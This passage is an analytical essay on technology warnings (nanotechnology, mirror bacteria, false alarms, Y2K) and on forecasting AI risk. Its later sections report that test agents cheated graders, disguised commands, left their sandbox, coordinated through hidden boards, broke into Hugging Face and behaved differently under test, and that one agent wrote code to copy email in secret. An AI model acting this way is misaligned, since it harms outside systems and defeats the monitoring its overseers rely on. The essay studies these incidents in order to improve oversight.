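The arithmetic is right, but it assumes that such a machine can exist and never runs out of energy or materials. The chemist Richard Smalley argued that nobody could build one, because its fingers would be too thick and too sticky to place single atoms. Living bacteria copy themselves, so small replicators are possible. But bacteria are fragile and limited by food, and nobody has shown how to make an artificial replicator that would do better.

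In 2003 the British government asked the Royal Society and the Royal Academy of Engineering to study nanotechnology. Their report, *Nanoscience and nanotechnologies*, appeared in July 2004 and dismissed self-copying machines as too remote to concern regulators. Drexler had by then moved closer to this view. In a paper published that June, he and Chris Phoenix argued that nanoscale manufacturing would not need machines that could copy themselves uncontrolled, and that nobody would build such a machine by accident.

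The academies were more worried about loose particles and fibres. Grinding a material more finely exposes more surface, where chemical reactions take place. A gram of particles 50 nanometres across has 100 times the surface of a gram of particles 5,000 nanometres across. Researchers also knew from asbestos that long, thin fibres could cause cancer decades after people breathed them in. The academies therefore recommended that regulators treat nanoparticles as new chemicals, even if the same substance was already sold in larger pieces, and that laboratories and factories handle them as if they were hazardous.

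This warning was partly right. In 2008 a team led from Edinburgh injected carbon nanotubes, which are tiny hollow fibres, into the abdomens of mice. Long, straight tubes caused asbestos-like inflammation, but short or tangled ones did not. The World Health Organization's cancer agency later classified one type of nanotube as possibly carcinogenic to humans and said it could not classify the others. Injecting nanotubes into mice is very different from exposing workers to them in a factory, but the results gave manufacturers a good reason to avoid long, straight tubes.

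The British government was slow to respond. It did not set up the research centre the academies had asked for, which would have cost £5 million to £6 million a year. Its own advisers found in 2007 that it had been spending an average of only about £600,000 a year on research into the health and environmental effects of nanomaterials.

### Nordmann's objection

In *If and Then* (2007), Nordmann explained how speculative ethics goes wrong. An ethicist begins with a possibility, such as "if machines could read our thoughts", and continues with a consequence, such as "then we would need new laws on privacy". By the end, the "if" has disappeared, and readers feel they must deal with the consequence now. Nordmann thought this wasted ethical concern, which is in short supply.

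The case of nanotechnology seems to support him, because grey goo was far more famous than particle toxicity. But the fame of grey goo also helped bring about the academies' inquiry, after which officials had at least heard about the particles. Fear of grey goo may therefore have drawn attention to particle toxicity as well as away from it.

The philosopher Rebecca Roache replied to Nordmann in 2008 that ethicists should concentrate on what matters most, which may not be what is happening now or what is most likely to happen. If ethicists refused to discuss speculative futures, she argued, scientists would have no ethical guidance about which futures to pursue.

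Nordmann is right about the vanishing "if". Suppose a technology has a 5% chance of arriving, and a 20% chance of causing a certain harm if it does. The chance of that harm is 0.05 × 0.20 = 1%, and an argument that treats the technology's arrival as certain overstates it twentyfold. But 1% can still justify action if the harm is great enough, so Roache is right that remoteness alone is no reason to ignore a danger. A more useful test is whether the imagined future affects a decision somebody has to make today. Grey goo hardly met that test in 2004, since nobody was close to building the machines. Mirror life is also speculative, but research funders face a real choice about it now.

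### Mirror life

Many biological molecules could exist in two forms that are mirror images of each other, like left-handed and right-handed gloves. All known life builds its DNA from right-handed components and its proteins from left-handed ones. A mirror organism would have all of these reversed. Evolution cannot produce one from existing life, because all of these molecules would have to change at once. But chemists can already make large mirror proteins and stretches of mirror DNA, and other researchers are learning to build simple cells from non-living parts. If both lines of work succeed, somebody could combine them to make a mirror bacterium.

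Adamala, Agashe and colleagues (2024), in *Confronting risks of mirror life*, warned in the journal *Science* that nobody should do so. Their argument has several steps:

- A mirror bacterium could live on nutrients that have no handedness, which are common in nature and inside animals.
- Immune systems recognise microbes partly by the shape of their molecules, so they might respond weakly to it.
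- The viruses that infect ordinary bacteria could not infect it, and many predators might be unable to eat it.
- It could therefore spread through many ecosystems and infect an unusually wide range of animals and plants, including people.

The third step is firm for viruses, because a virus has to fit its host's molecules. Experiments support part of the second, because mirror proteins resist the cutting that normally helps an immune system recognise an invader, and they do not reliably trigger antibodies. The last step is much less certain. A mirror bacterium would be worse at using many of the foods around it, and nobody knows whether freedom from predators would make up for that. Michael Kay, a co-author of the warning, said there was not enough information for a definitive estimate of the risk (quoted in IFLScience's *What are mirror bacteria and are they a threat to humanity*). Researchers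 can test mirror molecules safely, but a direct test would require making a mirror bacterium, which the warning was meant to prevent.

The paper argued that safeguards would not solve the problem. Scientists could make the bacterium dependent on a food that exists only in the laboratory, as they did with the weakened strains after Asilomar. But mistakes or evolution could defeat this safeguard, and others could repeat the work without it.

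The 38 authors came from nine countries, and some had long-term goals of creating mirror bacteria. Most were sceptical of the danger at first. Kate Adamala, a biologist at the University of Minnesota, had received a grant for early work towards a mirror cell and gave up that line of research. The warning is more credible because these scientists had something to lose if it was right. But the warning should not count as 38 separate opinions, since they all worked on the same analysis.

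They also warned early. Two of them estimated in Think Global Health that the first mirror bacterium was 10 to 30 years away. Seven years earlier, the organisers of the bioengineering scan had left out the wider field that includes mirror bacteria, organisms with unfamiliar chemistry, partly because it seemed too distant.

Adamala and colleagues recommended that funders refuse to support attempts to create mirror bacteria, and that governments prevent the production of a complete mirror genome or a complete set of mirror proteins. The researchers wanted no new restrictions on most other work with mirror molecules, which could make long-lasting medicines because the body breaks them down slowly. They invited criticism, and several of them helped plan meetings in Paris, Manchester and Singapore to examine the findings, according to *Mirror bacteria report call for a global discussion about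 possible risks* (2024).

In 2025 UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a precautionary worldwide moratorium on creating mirror life. Scientists disagreed mainly about how early in the research leading to such an organism a ban should begin. A mirror ribosome, the molecular machine that would assemble mirror proteins, could help produce drugs, but it would also remove one of the main obstacles to making a mirror cell. In September 2025 Ting Zhu, a Chinese chemist who works on such molecules, argued in *Nature* that the danger was too distant and uncertain to justify stopping research on mirror-image molecular biology. In January 2026 the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* complained that the international community still had no plan to deal with the risk.

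Zhu's side is right that a ban on mirror ribosomes would give up useful research now. But Collingridge's dilemma is unusually mild for mirror bacteria, because few laboratories are involved, no industry depends on them, and the authors think the possible benefits are small and available by other means. Banning the finished organism would therefore lose little even if the warning proves wrong. The case for banning the ribosome is weaker and depends on how many difficult steps would remain after somebody had built one.

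### When a warning informs the wrong people

A malicious person can also learn what to try from a published warning. The philosopher Nick Bostrom called this an information hazard. In 1999 Ayman al-Zawahiri, then a leader of the group that became part of al-Qaeda, wrote in a memo that his side had become aware of biological weapons only because its enemies kept saying how easy they were to make. American experts had meant those statements as a call for better defences.

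Whether to publish a warning depends on who is most likely to cause the harm. Suppose there is a 2% chance that researchers will create a dangerous organism because they do not understand the risk, and a 0.1% chance that somebody will create it on purpose. A public warning cuts the chance of an accident to 0.5% but raises the chance of deliberate misuse to 0.4%. The total falls from 2.1% to 0.9%, so the warning is worth publishing. If the chance of an accident were only 0.2% and the warning cut it to 0.05%, the total would rise from 0.3% to 0.45%.

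Mirror life looks more like the first case. Well-meaning scientists were already working towards it, and a malicious group would still need large investments and major technical advances. The scientists who raised the alarm also could not have warned the whole field in private. Still, they published a technical report of about 300 pages that might help a malicious group decades from now, and nobody yet knows whether a shorter report would have persuaded as many scientists.

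More secrecy would make sense for the genome-building technique, which small laboratories can already use. An official could tell the ministry which suppliers do not screen their orders, and tell the public only that screening is incomplete. But secrecy prevents outsiders from checking a warning, so someone independent should see the full version.

Leaving the decision to individuals also makes a mistaken publication more likely. If ten researchers discover the same danger and each independently has a 10% chance of mistakenly publishing it, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. Researchers can lower this risk by agreeing to consult each other before publishing.

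### How common are false alarms?

Three technologies are too few to show how often warnings are right. The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* is the most ambitious attempt to learn from more cases. Its first volume, published in 2001, covers 14 hazards that people acted on too late. Reports of radiation injuries appeared in 1896, and the first clear warning about asbestos came in 1898, a century before Britain banned it completely.

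These were already well-known hazards, so the editors had picked warnings that proved right. They had asked industry for examples of unnecessary precautions but received none that they considered suitable. In the second volume, in 2013, Hansen and Tickner, in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, filled this gap. They collected 88 cases that critics had described as over-regulation. To count as a false alarm, a case had to meet two conditions: a government had taken regulatory action, and later evidence gave at least 67% confidence that the suspected risk did not exist. Adding up the verdicts in their list gives:

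| Verdict | Cases |
|---|---|
| The risk was real | 28 |
| The evidence is still uncertain | 32 |
| There was an alarm but no regulation | 11 |
| Critics had considered only part of the risk | 7 |
| The dispute was about trading one risk for another | 6 |
| False alarm | 4 |

The best-documented of the four false alarms began in January 1976, when 12 soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey fell ill with a new influenza virus and one died. The virus resembled the one that had killed at least 40 million people in 1918 and 1919. President Gerald Ford decided to vaccinate the whole country, at a cost of $135 million. One adviser had suggested making the vaccine and storing it until there was a clearer sign of a pandemic, but officials thought distributing it would then take too long. About 40 million people had received it when doctors noticed more cases of a rare nerve disease among them, roughly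 one in 100,000 to 200,000. The government suspended the programme, and the expected pandemic never came.

Ford's advisers were right to make the vaccine, since they could not know that the virus would disappear. The decision to start injecting people was harder to justify. A British team had infected six volunteers with the virus and seen only mild symptoms in four of them, and the disease had not spread elsewhere. The officials could have waited for a trigger such as a second outbreak, though they would have risked losing weeks if the pandemic had come.

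The other false alarms concerned a maize disease, the sweetener saccharin and food irradiation. Saccharin causes bladder cancer in rats, but most scientists now think the mechanism does not operate in people.

Hansen and Tickner conclude that false alarms are "few and far between" compared with missed warnings, but their own figures do not establish this. Without the 24 cases they excluded for reasons other than the strength of the evidence, 64 remain. Of these, 4 were false alarms and 32 are uncertain, so the share of false alarms could be anywhere from 6%, if all the uncertain risks turn out to be real, to 56%, if none do.

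The definition also leaves out some harmful mistakes. A small study in 1998 suggested a link between the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine and autism. Larger studies found no link, but some British parents had already refused the vaccine. Hansen and Tickner did not count this as a false alarm because no government restricted the vaccine. That is reasonable in a study of regulation, but a study of warnings should count it.

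Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, criticised an earlier version of the study on different grounds, saying that it labelled uncertain risks as "real", for example by treating ambiguous statistical links as proof of a cause. Hansen and Tickner accept that such judgements are partly subjective, and published the full list so that others could repeat the exercise.

How the researchers found their cases matters as much as how they judged them. Most came from a few writers hostile to regulation, who had counted global warming and the link between second-hand smoke and lung cancer as false alarms. Such claims were easy to reject. Needless rules that nobody complained about in print would not have reached the list. The study is good evidence that many famous "false alarms" were not false alarms, but it cannot show what share of all warnings are false. To estimate that, researchers would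 have to collect all the warnings that scientists made in, say, 1980 and follow each of them.

### The Year 2000 fault

The 88 supposed false alarms include acid rain and the destruction of the ozone layer. The EUISS, the European Union's institute for security studies, describes both as successful warnings, because governments cut the pollution responsible. It also counts the warning about the Year 2000 computer fault as a success.

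To save memory, programmers had long stored years as two digits, so 1960 became 60 and 2000 would become 00. In 2000, a program calculating the age of someone born in 1960 would subtract 60 from 00 and get −60. The American programmer Bob Bemer had warned about this since the 1970s, but most organisations began repairs only in the later 1990s, spending hundreds of billions of dollars worldwide by common estimates. Very little went wrong on 1 January 2000, and many people concluded that the experts had exaggerated.

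That conclusion doesn't follow. Suppose somebody thinks it equally likely that the fault is serious and that it is trivial. A serious fault has an 80% chance of causing a disaster if nobody repairs it, and repairs remove 95% of that danger, which leaves a 4% chance. A trivial fault never causes one. After a quiet New Year, the chance that the fault was serious is:

(0.5 × 0.96) ÷ (0.5 × 0.96 + 0.5 × 1) = 49%

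The quiet night moved the estimate by only one percentage point. If nobody had repaired anything, it would have lowered the estimate to 17%.

Sceptics of the Y2K repairs pointed out that some countries, such as Italy, started late and spent much less than others, yet had few serious problems. This suggests that some of the money went on unnecessary work. It does not show that the repairs were useless, because those countries also used software that suppliers elsewhere had already corrected, and many could fix minor failures afterwards.

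Some of the failures show what the date fault could do. In early 2000, a computer in Sheffield miscalculated the ages of pregnant women, and more than 150 of them received wrong results from a screening test for Down's syndrome. Engineers had also found and corrected many date errors in tests before the deadline. Records of those tests are much better evidence of whether the warning was justified than how little went wrong on the night, and an organisation that wants to judge a warning later should keep them. It can also leave a few unimportant systems unrepaired and see what happens to them.

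## Applying foresight to advanced AI

Weather forecasting succeeded because forecasters had dense observations, a tested theory, many similar cases and quick feedback. People who try to foresee the dangers of advanced AI have each of these only in part.

| | Weather | Advanced AI |
|---|---|---|
| Observation | Stations, ships and satellites report around the clock, and countries share the data | Many tests of ability and some incident reports, but companies keep much of the best evidence |
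| Theory | The physics of air | Regular links between computing power and performance, but no accepted account of how ability leads to harm |
| Repetition | New weather every day | Thousands of test runs, but new models every few months and no past catastrophe |
| Feedback | By the next day | Minutes for a programming test, weeks for hidden misbehaviour, decades for some forecasts |

### What outsiders can observe

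Anyone can put up a rain gauge, but most records of how AI systems behave belong to the companies that build them. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reported in late September that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of security incidents. METR had documented 44 cases in which AI agents acted against their users' intentions, broke out of test environments or faked results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. (An agent is an AI system that carries out a series of actions by itself, using tools such as a web browser.)

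Neither number gives a base rate, because "incident" has no agreed definition and a count is hard to interpret without the total number of runs. A hundred incidents would be a rate of 1% in 10,000 runs but 0.001% in 10 million.

Outsiders sometimes find evidence. In early September, Reuters described thousands of agents, apparently OpenAI's, that had used an abandoned German wiki to trade answers to a timed test. Volunteers then kept finding more such sites, according to Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026). They could find them only because the agents had left traces in public.

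The law fills some of the gaps. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, gives developers 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. Most of the Act's definitions of such an incident require a death, an injury or a catastrophe. A break-in that hurts nobody would count mainly if the model had deceived its developer to get around controls in a way that showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to report serious incidents to the AI Office, but "serious" also mostly means actual harm there. A voluntary code accompanying the EU Act goes further, giving signatories five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach.

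Reporting rules that apply only after someone is hurt leave out many of the near misses that forecasters could learn the most from.

Independent evaluators can see more. Sarma and colleagues list METR, Epoch AI, Apollo Research, RAND, Britain's AI Security Institute and the American Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and say that such groups lack the money to keep pace with the companies. (RAND published that assessment, so it has an interest in the recommendation that governments should pay for more of this work.)

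Outside investigators usually need an AI company's consent to get access. After OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems in July 2026, two people from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) says that the investigators took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report. METR says that, apart from removals noted in the text, OpenAI took out nothing important to the conclusions. METR also admits that, while editing, it considered that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders again. It now wants independent researchers to lead or review such investigations, and to be able to run the models involved and examine their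 training data.

### Why the measurements are distorted

An AI system may behave differently when its input looks like a test. In 2025, researchers gave language models a mixture of test transcripts and real conversations and asked which were which. The best models did much better than chance, though not as well as people. If a model is more careful in situations it classifies as tests, good test results will make it seem safer than it will be in use.

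The agents in the July incident also adapted to how they expected to be graded. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), some of them found the published description of their test, which said that a grader would check both the answer and how they had reached it. Most already had the right answer by cheating, so they spent days looking for ways to satisfy or deceive this second check, which OpenAI's version of the grader did not include.

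Some agents even tampered with the evidence. In about 7% of the transcripts METR evaluated, an agent had disguised one command as another. These cases were small, and the agents were trying to fool the automated grader, but investigators rely on the same transcripts. METR also had so many long transcripts that it delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which it describes as often unreliable.

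Developers also measure their own progress and benefit from good results. OpenAI paid for the development of FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics, and had access to most of the problems and solutions. The mathematicians who wrote the problems did not learn this until the day OpenAI announced its o3 model's score. Meta entered a specially tuned version of its Llama 4 Maverick model in a public ranking, rather than the version it released. Sarma and colleagues, who describe both cases, add that outside evaluators often get substantially lower scores than developers report.

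### Theory, repetition and feedback

The best-tested regularities in AI are the scaling laws, which relate a model's errors on its training task to the computing power and data used to train it. If each tenfold increase in computing power cut the error by 10%, a thousandfold increase would cut it by about 27% (1 − 0.9³). A developer can use a rule like this to plan a training run, but not to predict whether the finished model will be able to break into a computer network.

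Part of the difficulty is that steady improvement in small steps can look like a sudden new ability. Suppose a task has ten steps and the model must get all of them right:

| Success on each step | Success on the whole task |
|---|---|
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 95% | 60% |
| 99% | 90% |

Sarma and colleagues describe research which found that some apparent jumps in ability disappear when researchers use a finer measure than right or wrong. Success on the individual steps of a dangerous task may therefore give earlier warning than success on the whole task, so forecasters should track both.

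Even a perfect forecast of what AI can do would not show how those abilities lead to harm. OpenAI attributes the July incident to four patterns: cheating to get a better score, persistence on impossible tasks, unauthorised communication, and agents taking on each other's goals. Some evidence supports the second. No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks (22%), yet these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with each other. This suggests that giving a persistent agent impossible tasks is dangerous, and other developers could check whether the same is true of their models.

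However, that explanation came after the event and doesn't cover everything. On 18 November OpenAI disclosed that an agent had written programs to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient, although it never ran them. Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’* reports that OpenAI suspected this was a side effect of training the model to resist malicious instructions, but wasn't certain.

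Researchers can test for this sort of misbehaviour as often as they like and learn which precautions work. After the July incident, OpenAI built a test of how often a model compromises the computers around it. It found that the rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the instructions and software used in ChatGPT.

Measuring how often agents do something when run separately can mislead if agents influence each other once deployed together. Suppose one agent in 10,000 would set up a hidden message board. A trial of 100 agents would almost certainly include no such agent. Among 30,000 agents, the chance that at least one does it is 1 − 0.9999³⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 95%, and the others may then join in. Each new model may also behave differently from the last, so a measured rate may be wrong within months.

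Developers received feedback slowly in this case. OpenAI connected its agents with the break-in on 20 July, 69 days after one agent first sent a message to others on 12 May. Meanwhile, the models received faster but worse feedback. In one training run, the training system gave a high reward to an agent that had exploited a flaw to copy the program it was supposed to recreate.

### RAND's assessment of AI forecasting

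Sarma and colleagues examined how well anyone can forecast artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as systems that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as people. They found surveys, prediction markets, trend lines and models based on computing power, but little evidence about which of these methods to trust.

The most basic problem is that AGI has not arrived, so forecasts of its date cannot be checked against an outcome. A study of 95 older predictions found that those by experts were indistinguishable from those by non-experts and from predictions that had already failed. Nobody knows whether to give more weight to people who understand AI or to people who are good at forecasting. In an exercise that ran from 2021 to 2023, superforecasters underestimated progress on AI tests by the widest margins, and they continued to do so in the second year, when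 AI researchers' forecasts had improved.

Tests of AI models also become less useful over time. Researchers introduced MMLU, a set of questions in 57 subjects, in 2020, when OpenAI's GPT-3 scored about 43% and human experts about 90%. By 2023 GPT-4 scored 86.4%. Many later models scored in the high 80s, so the test was of little use for comparing them. Some of the gain may have come from training data that included the questions. When researchers hid one of the possible answers, GPT-4 guessed the missing text correctly 57% of the time.

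Sarma and colleagues recommend harder tests, secret questions and questions that change every month. They cite FrontierMath as a test designed to last. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) reports that Epoch AI declared FrontierMath's hardest tier saturated that September, 14 months after launching it. Replacing tests frequently is therefore safer than trying to write one that lasts.

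Independent checks of influential forecasting models are also rare. The best known model, Ajeya Cotra's Biological Anchors (2020), estimates when developers could afford enough computing power to train a system comparable in some ways to a human brain. Estimates of the brain's computing power differ by several orders of magnitude, so changing that input alone can produce very different dates. Critics have discussed the assumptions carefully, but no outside team has systematically reproduced the results, looked for coding errors or tried other assumptions. Weather centres, in contrast, have competed and compared results for decades.

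The assessment then ranks the available signals by their robustness:

| Signal | Robustness | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in computing power | High | Necessary for better AI, but not enough by itself |
| Investment | High | Investors can be wrong together |
| Forecasts moving earlier | High | Different definitions and biased groups of participants |
| Scaling laws continuing to hold | Medium | May fail if training methods change |
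| Specific dates | Low | No track record, and small changes in assumptions matter a lot |
| Economic effects | Low | Experts disagree about how fast AI will spread |

"High" means that a signal is consistent and comes from independent sources, not that it predicts dates accurately. The ranking is sensible at both ends, since chips and data centres can be counted, while a date for AGI depends on several guesses. The high rating for the trend towards earlier forecast dates is more doubtful. In the largest survey of AI researchers, the median date for machines that outperform people at every task moved 13 years closer in one year. That may reflect real progress, but a method whose results can change so much in a year is also unstable. The surveys, markets and models are not fully independent either. Sarma and colleagues themselves point out that forecasters and AI companies share social networks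 and incentives, which can lead them to make the same mistakes.

Language models wrote most of the assessment's text. RAND's researchers gave GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 outlines and directions, then checked and revised the drafts. They found invented references, outdated facts and overstated claims, and each author checked every reference before publication. They saw no consistent bias in the errors, but acknowledged that different models might share blind spots. The models also came from three of the companies whose progress the assessment discusses.

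This method did not remove every inconsistency. One table lists AI as still well below expert level on the reasoning test ARC-AGI-2, although an earlier chapter gives a score of about 85% for one model. But the method is disclosed, so readers know what to check, and the main findings rest on published evidence that anyone can look up.

### The Hugging Face break-in

Hugging Face is an online platform where developers share AI models and data. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, using a set of exercises called ExploitGym. The agents were supposed to work alone, without internet access. Together, the accounts by OpenAI and METR and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) give this sequence:

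| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | During training, an agent leaves a note for other agents in a shared software store |
| Late May | An internal team notices messages between agents and forbidden internet access |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert, but staff on call decide that the test can continue |
| 4 to 8 July | Agents overload the store, OpenAI repairs it, and testing resumes |
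| 8 July | Agents set up a new message board |
| 11 to 13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face's systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the break-in |
| 19 to 20 July | Another alert leads OpenAI to the agents and then to their part in the break-in |

METR found that about 1,200 agents had sent each other more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of the agents had joined the attack. They assigned each other tasks. A few agents refused to take part. The agents also gained control of part of OpenAI's own research systems, but OpenAI says this did not affect customers' data.

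OpenAI and METR differ slightly about the purpose of the attack. OpenAI writes that a main cause was agents looking for solutions online, while METR concludes that most of the attackers were trying to find out how the grader worked. The difference matters for preventing a repeat, because hiding the answers better would not have removed the second reason for the attack.

Anthropic and Meta said that their models had also hacked real systems during tests. Britain's AI Security Institute found that agents built on OpenAI's and Anthropic's models had taken unauthorised actions online during its evaluations, according to Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*.

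### What people had foreseen

People had warned for years that AI systems would pursue a score in ways their designers did not intend. In its account of the incident, OpenAI cites its own example from about a decade earlier, in which a program playing a boat-racing game went in circles collecting points instead of finishing the race.

OpenAI's September 2024 safety report on its o1 model described a closer precedent. During a hacking test, the model's target was not working. The model searched the network, found a badly configured system and used it to get the answer another way. Nobody was harmed, but the case combined a broken task, a persistent model and a weakness in the surrounding computers, which were also the main elements of what happened in July 2026.

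Later warnings were broader. *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, described a hypothetical model that might be able to hack into servers, copy itself and avoid detection if it escaped. In December 2025, Carpenter and colleagues listed autonomous systems acting "unpredictably outside of human oversight" among possible harms, but did not say when or how this might happen.

The warnings therefore identified the right kind of danger but were less successful at predicting when it would arrive. Most gave no date. *AI 2027* placed the risk of an AI escaping in January 2027, about six months after the real break-in. The two events match only partly, because the real agents are not known to have copied themselves to outside servers, but the comparison suggests that the danger came sooner than in a scenario many people thought too fast.

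The details surprised even specialists. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (Cotra, 2026), Cotra, who took part in METR's investigation, lists five things she had wrong beforehand. She had expected a few agents and found 1,200. She had thought reports of agents leaving notes for each other might be garbled. She had assumed the agents wanted the answers, and had not expected them to sacrifice their own scores to help the group or to try so hard to alter their records. She underestimated the incident even though OpenAI had already announced it.

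Hindsight makes this record look better than it was, because old warnings that resemble a known event are easy to find. As with earlier technologies, working out how often warnings came true would require a full list of them, including those about financial fraud or attacks on power stations. Nobody seems to have made such a list for AI agents.

Some relevant knowledge also stayed among security specialists. Xbow, whose agents look for security holes in clients' systems with permission, once forgot to switch on its safeguards during a laboratory test. Its agent broke into a system and stole passwords, about seven months before the Hugging Face attack became public (Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026)). At a conference in August, security specialists said that agents leaving their test environments was nothing new, and were surprised that AI companies had lacked the controls to see it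 as it happened (Axios' *AI agents have a history of escaping tests* (2026)). Yet Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) describes leading AI researchers as caught off guard. A horizon scan that included both groups might have brought this knowledge to the people running the tests.

### Whether the warnings led to preparation

OpenAI's preparations included software that scans a model's written reasoning and flags suspicious plans. The software monitored many training runs and most of the company's internal use of programming agents, but not the July tests, where the trouble started. OpenAI had also relaxed the models' other safeguards so that it could measure their full abilities.

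OpenAI says that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents reached Hugging Face. That estimate is probably too favourable, because the company improved its monitors during the investigation, using what it had learned about this incident. They may do less well on an incident that nobody has studied yet.

The early signs also did not reach anyone who both understood them and could act on them. An internal team had noticed the messages in late May, but the leaders who dealt with the July outage either did not know about them or did not understand their significance. OpenAI repaired the software store and restarted the tests, and within hours the agents had a new message board.

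Staff could have applied the cost-loss rule to the alert on 27 June. Suppose stopping the test for a day would have cost $50,000 and a break-in would have cost $50 million. If stopping would have prevented a break-in, it was worthwhile as long as the chance of one was above 0.1%, even if staff thought a break-in unlikely. OpenAI has since adopted a rule that works this way. For the most severe alerts, staff must pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI has also specified who can stop a test and who can approve restarting it.

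Some experts see the incidents mainly as human mistakes. According to Axios' *Humans are leaving the door wide open for AI hacking* (2026), they blamed preventable weaknesses in the test environments and noted that the models were trying to complete their assigned tests. Better isolation would have stopped much of what happened. But the models' harmless purpose is limited comfort to the affected company, and OpenAI had tested its isolation, yet the agents still found unknown flaws in it. Developers need to assume that some barriers will fail and monitor what happens behind them.

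Most of the new precautions came after the damage. Britain's AI Security Institute began building tighter network controls and monitoring that can block an agent as it acts. OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" and now requires monitoring of its more capable models whenever they use tools in training or evaluation. Companies had developed safeguards in response to earlier warnings, but OpenAI applied them to its own tests only after a real break-in.

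### Too new, too ordinary or too fast?

Carpenter and colleagues make the best case that AI is too new for ordinary foresight. When a company tests a new drug, doctors already know what liver damage looks like and only have to find out how often the drug causes it. With advanced AI, nobody can list everything that might go wrong, and analysts cannot estimate the probability of events they have not thought of. Sarma and colleagues report the related objection that researchers disagree even about what would count as evidence of general intelligence, so more data may not settle their disputes.

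Cotra's surprises support this view, because nobody had estimated the odds of 700 agents cooperating to attack another company. But a precaution can work against a danger that nobody has described in detail. Isolating the computers, monitoring the agents and giving somebody the authority to stop a test would all have helped, whatever the agents were trying to do. Carpenter and colleagues also see a use for foresight, since their remedy is to write more scenarios.

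Others think AI is an ordinary technology that will spread slowly enough to leave time to adapt. Sarma and colleagues cite Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) for this view. Firms have to reorganise their work, regulators have to approve new uses, and courts have to decide who is liable when something goes wrong. People can also overestimate how much AI helps them. In a trial by METR, experienced programmers took 19% longer when they used AI tools from early 2025, although they believed the tools had made them about 20% faster. Those tools are now far out of date, but the programmers' misjudgment is still a reason to distrust people's own reports of AI's benefits.

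This is a good argument about jobs and economic growth, where governments can watch the effects and respond. It is less reassuring about dangers that arise inside an AI company. The agents attacked Hugging Face during a test, and the model that did most of the damage was never meant for release, so the harm didn't depend on customers adopting it. The ordinary-technology view is still useful here because it directs attention to familiar remedies such as secure networks, incident investigations and clear responsibility.

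People who expect very rapid progress complain instead that yearly scans and reports are too slow. The *International AI Safety Report*, a scientific review by experts from many countries, first appeared in January 2025 and needed two updates, in October and November, to cover new developments before its second edition came out in February 2026. If the time horizons of AI systems double every four months, they grow eightfold between annual scans. Only 60 days passed between the first note to other agents in May and the attack on Hugging Face.

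Sarma and colleagues suggest that monitoring may have to resemble financial trading, with analysts interpreting many continuously updated indicators. AI companies would track how much of their research AI does and how many experiments it runs, in a standard form that they could later share with governments. Continuous monitoring would suit fast-moving dangers but produce more false alarms, so someone would have to measure how often each indicator was wrong and drop the unreliable ones. A yearly scan is still frequent enough for slower changes, such as new laws or shifts in employment.

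Cotra's own forecast shows how hard it is to check claims about the near future. In August 2026 she wrote that frontier agents would probably be able, within six months, to set up and maintain a hidden operation inside an AI company. The deadline makes this easier to check than most warnings. But she gave no numerical probability, and an agent may have an ability without using it, so she would not be proved wrong if no such operation were reported by February 2027. A forecaster could instead give the chance that a major developer or an independent investigator will report such an operation by a certain date.

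The 2026 edition of the *International AI Safety Report* treats a wide range of outcomes by 2030 as plausible. Progress could slow or level off, perhaps because data or energy runs short. It could also continue at its recent rate, or accelerate dramatically if AI systems begin to speed up AI research. Almost any result would fit this range, so nobody can score it as a forecast, but governments can use it to test their plans. For example, a government that relies on yearly reviews could ask whether it would still notice a danger in time if AI research accelerated. It could also watch for signs of each outcome, such as larger training runs that bring little improvement, or a rising share of AI research done by AI.
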